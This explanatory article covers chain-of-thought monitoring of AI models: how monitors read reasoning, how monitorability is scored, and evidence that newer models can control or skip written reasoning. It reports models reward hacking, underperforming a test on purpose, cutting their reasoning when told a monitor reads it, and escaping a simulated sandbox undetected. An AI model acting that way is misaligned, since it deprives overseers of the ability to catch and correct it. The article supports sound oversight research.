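Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool that captures these patterns only approximately, and its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A concept may therefore be present even if the lens doesn't show the word for it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, but the company has released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside introduction, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

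A model can also do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. According to Anthropic, the patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time, and each forward pass has a fixed depth. A model can get from webs to a spider to eight legs in one pass, but it has to write out the steps of a long serial calculation.

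## What the text offers to human oversight, and why that is weakening

When a model has to write out a long plan, someone else can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument for supervising AI systems on this point. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations. They recommend using a chain-of-thought monitor. This automated system, usually another language model, reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The company running the model can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

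### The need to write and the habit of writing

The argument is that a forward pass has limited depth, so any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text. The worst things an AI system might do, such as copying itself out of a company's computers or secretly sabotaging research, would probably take that much planning. Models also learn language from people and normally use words in their usual sense. A model that planned something serious would therefore have to write part of the plan in text that people could read.

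Korbak and colleagues do not claim that a model must write down the incriminating part of its reasoning. It might work through a difficult technical problem in the text but leave out the simple decision to misuse the solution. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require much reasoning. As people give AI systems more high-stakes work, a single bad decision could do great damage without a long plan.

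Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do without writing it down. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training rewards, a decision that presumably didn't require long reasoning. This habit has helped researchers catch misbehaviour, but a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model is behaving well if it could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it.

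A model may write out its reasoning because the task requires it or because it tends to, and either reason can weaken without the other. The model needs to write less when it can do more work in each forward pass. Its tendency to write out reasoning can change with training, or because the model detects that someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of the early success of monitoring was due to need and how much to tendency.

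Their argument applies better to reasoning models than to the prompted models of 2022. A prompted chat model's chain of thought is part of its answer, so the training that makes answers look helpful and harmless shapes it too. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only the result, so the text before it may include things the model would not put in an answer.

Developers can easily undo this advantage. They might reward the chain of thought for being short or for its style, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Even if they reward only the answer, training a model to give pleasing answers may also make its reasoning less revealing, because the same parameters produce both texts. Korbak and colleagues also worried that much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable language, and that new network designs could let models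 reason at length without writing.

### How OpenAI tests monitors

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) presented 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a monitor that can't read French can't use even a complete account written in French. Monitorability is also a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit most of the computation behind an answer and still reveal that the model cheated.

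To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test to find out.

| Kind of test | How the researchers know what happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | they change one thing in the prompt and compare behaviour with and without it | a model does worse on a security test after reading that a display of advanced skill will prevent its release |
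| Process | the problem has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | any correct solution to a math problem has to use one of a few theorems |
| Outcome-property | the result itself settles the question | a program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, so the model must have tampered with something |

In the intervention tests, the monitor reads runs with and without the change. The researchers always tell it that the change was present, even when it wasn't, so that only the model's output can lead it to different conclusions. A single run may still be ambiguous, because a wrong answer on the security test could be deliberate or a mistake. The test can only show how often the monitor finds evidence of the change across many runs.

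The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it passes runs that don't. (Intervention tests use an adapted version.) Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs.

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs passed | Accuracy | g-mean² |
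|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 98.0% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| flags half of all runs at random | 10 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 50.0% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| reads the text with some skill | 16 of 20 | 931 of 980 | 94.7% | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |

The useless monitor in the first row has the highest accuracy because cheating is rare, but its g-mean² is zero. G-mean² also stays the same when cheating becomes more or less common, so researchers can compare a model that cheats often with one that seldom does. F1, a common alternative that combines the share of cheating runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, does change. For a monitor that is right about 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones, g-mean² is always 0.98, but F1 falls from 0.99 when half the runs involve cheating to 0.66 when one in 100 does.

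However, g-mean² does not show how many alarms are false. The skilled monitor in the table flags 65 runs, 49 of them honest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive an alarm is. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the operator can easily have the model try again.

### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Guan and colleagues, mostly using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, found that models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. Most models were fairly monitorable, though scores were very low on a test of whether the text reveals that a model is trying to please the user. Scores were also generally low when models wrote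 only short chains or the monitor saw only actions.

OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three from other companies on tests that did not involve tools. The monitor was also an OpenAI model, which may have helped it read the text of other OpenAI models.

Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in these tests. Across two of OpenAI's large training runs, it rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that this was only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

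To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning problems. A larger model does more computation per token, so it may need to write less to reach the same answer. The researchers therefore compared models with equal average scores on science, mathematics and programming. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

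A company could use this result by running the smaller model for longer. It would pay for more computation and might lose a little accuracy, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves 60% of a set of problems with 500 tokens each and a smaller one solves 59% with 4,000. The company would give up one percentage point of accuracy and some speed for eight times as much text to check. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

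Asking the model afterwards whether it had used a hint or done something "sketchy" also helped. Models disclosed more in the chain of thought before this reply than in the reply itself, so the chain of thought was more useful to the monitor. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for calculating g-mean² (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can run many of the same tests.

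### Control over the chain of thought

CoT controllability is how far a model can change the wording or content of its chain of thought when told to. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can make such changes on request might also be able to hide something in its chain of thought. OpenAI began reporting CoT controllability in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and titled its announcement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

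The accompanying study asked models ordinary questions and told them how to reason, for example by not using the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on the mistake and then used it four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, but the same models followed instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

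Press reports of the study give different highest scores. The Decoder gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives about 15.4%. Both put the lowest at 0.1%, and either range supports the finding that control was generally poor.

By September, it no longer held for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, reports results from Astra's system card, OpenAI's description of its safety tests. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9% when their chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

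Comparing the 60.9% directly with March's 0.3% would be misleading, because longer chains are harder to control, and 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, at least twice the length of the chains in the September figures. But the three September scores cover the same range of lengths, so the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% is evidence of a change between models.

Even without instructions to avoid particular words, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor would read it. It became still harder to monitor when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI says this does not mean Astra routinely deceives users or ignores safety controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

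Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a race between models becoming safer and models becoming harder to monitor. These trends are difficult to separate because, if OpenAI's flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less will get fewer flags even if its behaviour is no safer. A drop in flags is better evidence of safer behaviour when the flags are based on actions and results that the model can't leave out.

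### Solving more without writing

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without writing any intermediate text. This capability affects how much the model needs to write out its reasoning, while controllability mostly affects how far a reader can trust what it writes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

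Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 8.6 times better odds does not mean that Astra solved 8.6 times as many tasks. If Fable 5.1 solved 5% of a set of tasks, Astra would solve 31%. If Fable 5.1 solved 30%, Astra would solve 79%.

AISI measured the same ability by how long a problem takes a person. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The times are estimates of difficulty, and a problem that takes a person 40 minutes may need far fewer dependent steps from a network that has already learned the right theorem. Still, the comparison suggests a large increase in what models can do without writing anything an observer could read.

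One likely reason is recurrent depth, a design that OpenAI introduced with Astra, according to Understanding AI. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and reuses some layers before it writes the next token. A 100-layer network that runs twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer one while needing less memory.

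A written token carries little information, but an observer can read it. A loop can instead feed many of the network's internal numbers back into it, which carries more information, but nobody can read those numbers without tools for interpreting them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics in September that the depth of computation in the company's models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can still do only a limited number of serial steps in one forward pass, and a long enough serial calculation still has to go through the text.

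A factor of two can matter a lot for shorter problems, though. In the five-cup problem, doubling the depth of a network that combines swaps in pairs could in principle square the length of list it can handle, but that is a best case. When steps can't be combined, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps. Pachocki's figure also describes current models, but critics worry most about future ones that might loop many more times.

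### How scale changed sides

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly large models, because small ones made too many mistakes in the steps they wrote. Further improvement now lets models skip steps that earlier models had to write. Pachocki dates the first part of this change in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's base models predict text. He uses log-perplexity, or the average loss per token. The table adds the typical probability of the correct next token that each loss implies.

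| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive use of a chain of thought |
| a later model | about 0.76 | 47% | new results in mathematics |
| expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown abilities, and weaker methods for checking alignment |

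OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they can't be compared with Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2. But both sets of results link the productive use of written steps to how well the base model predicts text.

The timing of OpenAI's progress may explain why monitoring seemed to work well until recently. In thezvi's reading of the company's graph (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), base models barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Most of the gains then came from later training, especially training to reason in writing. More capable models therefore tended to write more, and OpenAI's December 2025 study examined models from this period. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape may be due to how OpenAI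 measured the losses, and a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 could also have affected it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that better base models consistently have greater no-CoT capability once their developers have trained them further. The post asks all the leading companies to publish both measurements. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of better prediction from that of size, data or design, which often change together. But the link is plausible for the same reason that large models in 2022 needed no help with one-step problems. As a model gets better at predicting text, it also learns to answer harder questions in a single pass.

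The need for written reasoning therefore shifts to harder problems. The earlier models AISI tested had to write out steps to solve a problem that takes a student 20 minutes. Astra perhaps does not, but it still has to for a research project that takes weeks. Oversight depends on whether a dangerous plan is hard enough to require writing, and that can change with each new model, even if nobody trains the model to hide anything.

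### OpenAI's study of causes

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. Lower perplexity and some changes in network design increased models' ability to solve tasks without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase their ability to control what their chains of thought contain. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

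The November finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability is compatible with the March study, in which reinforcement learning reduced it more than tenfold. The March result concerned training on problems with checkable answers, which gives a model no reward for obeying instructions about its reasoning. The model may therefore lose that ability while it learns to reason in whatever way produces correct answers.

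The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the training rewards and which examples it uses. Companies also train assistants to follow many kinds of instructions, and a model may apply that skill to its reasoning as well as its answers. Text from earlier models could teach the same thing if it includes reasoning that follows instructions about style. Neither study's summary establishes this explanation, but it fits both results better than a general rule that reinforcement learning helps or harms.

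The December result, that monitorability held steady during two large training runs, concerned a different quantity from controllability or no-CoT capability. A monitor can catch a model that could control its reasoning but doesn't. According to the Russian business site Инк, in some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Pachocki and colleagues call controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both are useful as early warnings because they show what a model could do if it had a reason to.

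### The UK institute's findings

In May 2026, AISI warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) that oversight was likely to weaken. It based this forecast on 25 expert interviews, published research and its own analysis. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from tests of new models before their release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

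The tests of CoT controllability point in the same direction as OpenAI's. Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though this remained difficult over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the models were explicitly instructed to do this, and the report has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another AISI test, a monitor saw only the model's actions as it tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to take part in 64% of runs. The 45% excludes those refusals, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly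 all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

This experiment shows the situation of an overseer who can no longer use the model's written reasoning, though it does not test chain-of-thought monitoring itself. OpenAI's December study had found that watching actions alone was much less effective than reading the reasoning. If newer models are also better at evading monitors that watch actions, overseers can't rely on those monitors to catch what the chain of thought no longer reveals.

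Access to the text does not always help a monitor, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored its predecessor, Astra. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. If it raised no false alarms, its g-mean² would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.49.

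This is the opposite of the usual result from 2025. OpenAI's system card does not explain it or state how many records the comparison included, so it could be an unusual case. The monitor may have accepted a plausible explanation for an action it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

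AISI still considers monitoring useful. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more now because developers can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and cites recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitorability. Understanding AI reports that the three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. In an open letter, they wrote that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not make changes that reduce it further.

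Korbak, Balesni and Wang give different reasons for their dismissals than OpenAI does. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, an outside research organization the company had invited to investigate a security incident. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, but that he never shared confidential information. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access that the company had given her and that she had asked it to remove.

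OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had breached its policies by mishandling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it encourages internal debate about such concerns. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, but it shows that the two sides agree on much of the technical problem. Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, says he too is worried about monitorability but that OpenAI has not weakened it much. The researchers think even the present decline is a reason to stop making changes that weaken it.

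### Training models to be easier to monitor

If training can weaken the habit of writing, it may also be able to strengthen it. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor approves of its chain of thought, but this could teach the model to write whatever satisfies the monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that uses no monitor. They add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

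$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the chain of thought and $Y$ is the output. $H(Y)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output before reading the chain, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty left after reading it. If there are two equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the chain makes one of them 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied 0.53 bits. If the chain would be the same whichever answer followed, it supplies 0 bits.

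Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose chains of thought researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing them or training the model against a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. In models that had not been altered this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer.

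The method rewards text that helps a reader predict the answer, even if the text doesn't reveal the reason for it. For example, a model that follows a hint can argue for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and a reader will still predict its answer. The training also encourages the model to write informative text without making it need that text to reach the answer. A model with high no-CoT capability could learn to write such text, but later training, or a reason to conceal something, might make it stop.

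Most of the other ways to keep the text useful would raise developers' expenses or reduce performance. Developers could accept the monitorability tax and run smaller models for longer, or avoid designs that let a model do more computation between tokens. A company that does either alone may fall behind its competitors. Pachocki has therefore proposed shared limits, defined partly by perplexity, on how far companies improve their base models until they reach a milestone such as a working successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

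Outsiders need comparable measurements of limits like these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that every developer give outside researchers access to chains of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect problems, and how much the text improves their detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.
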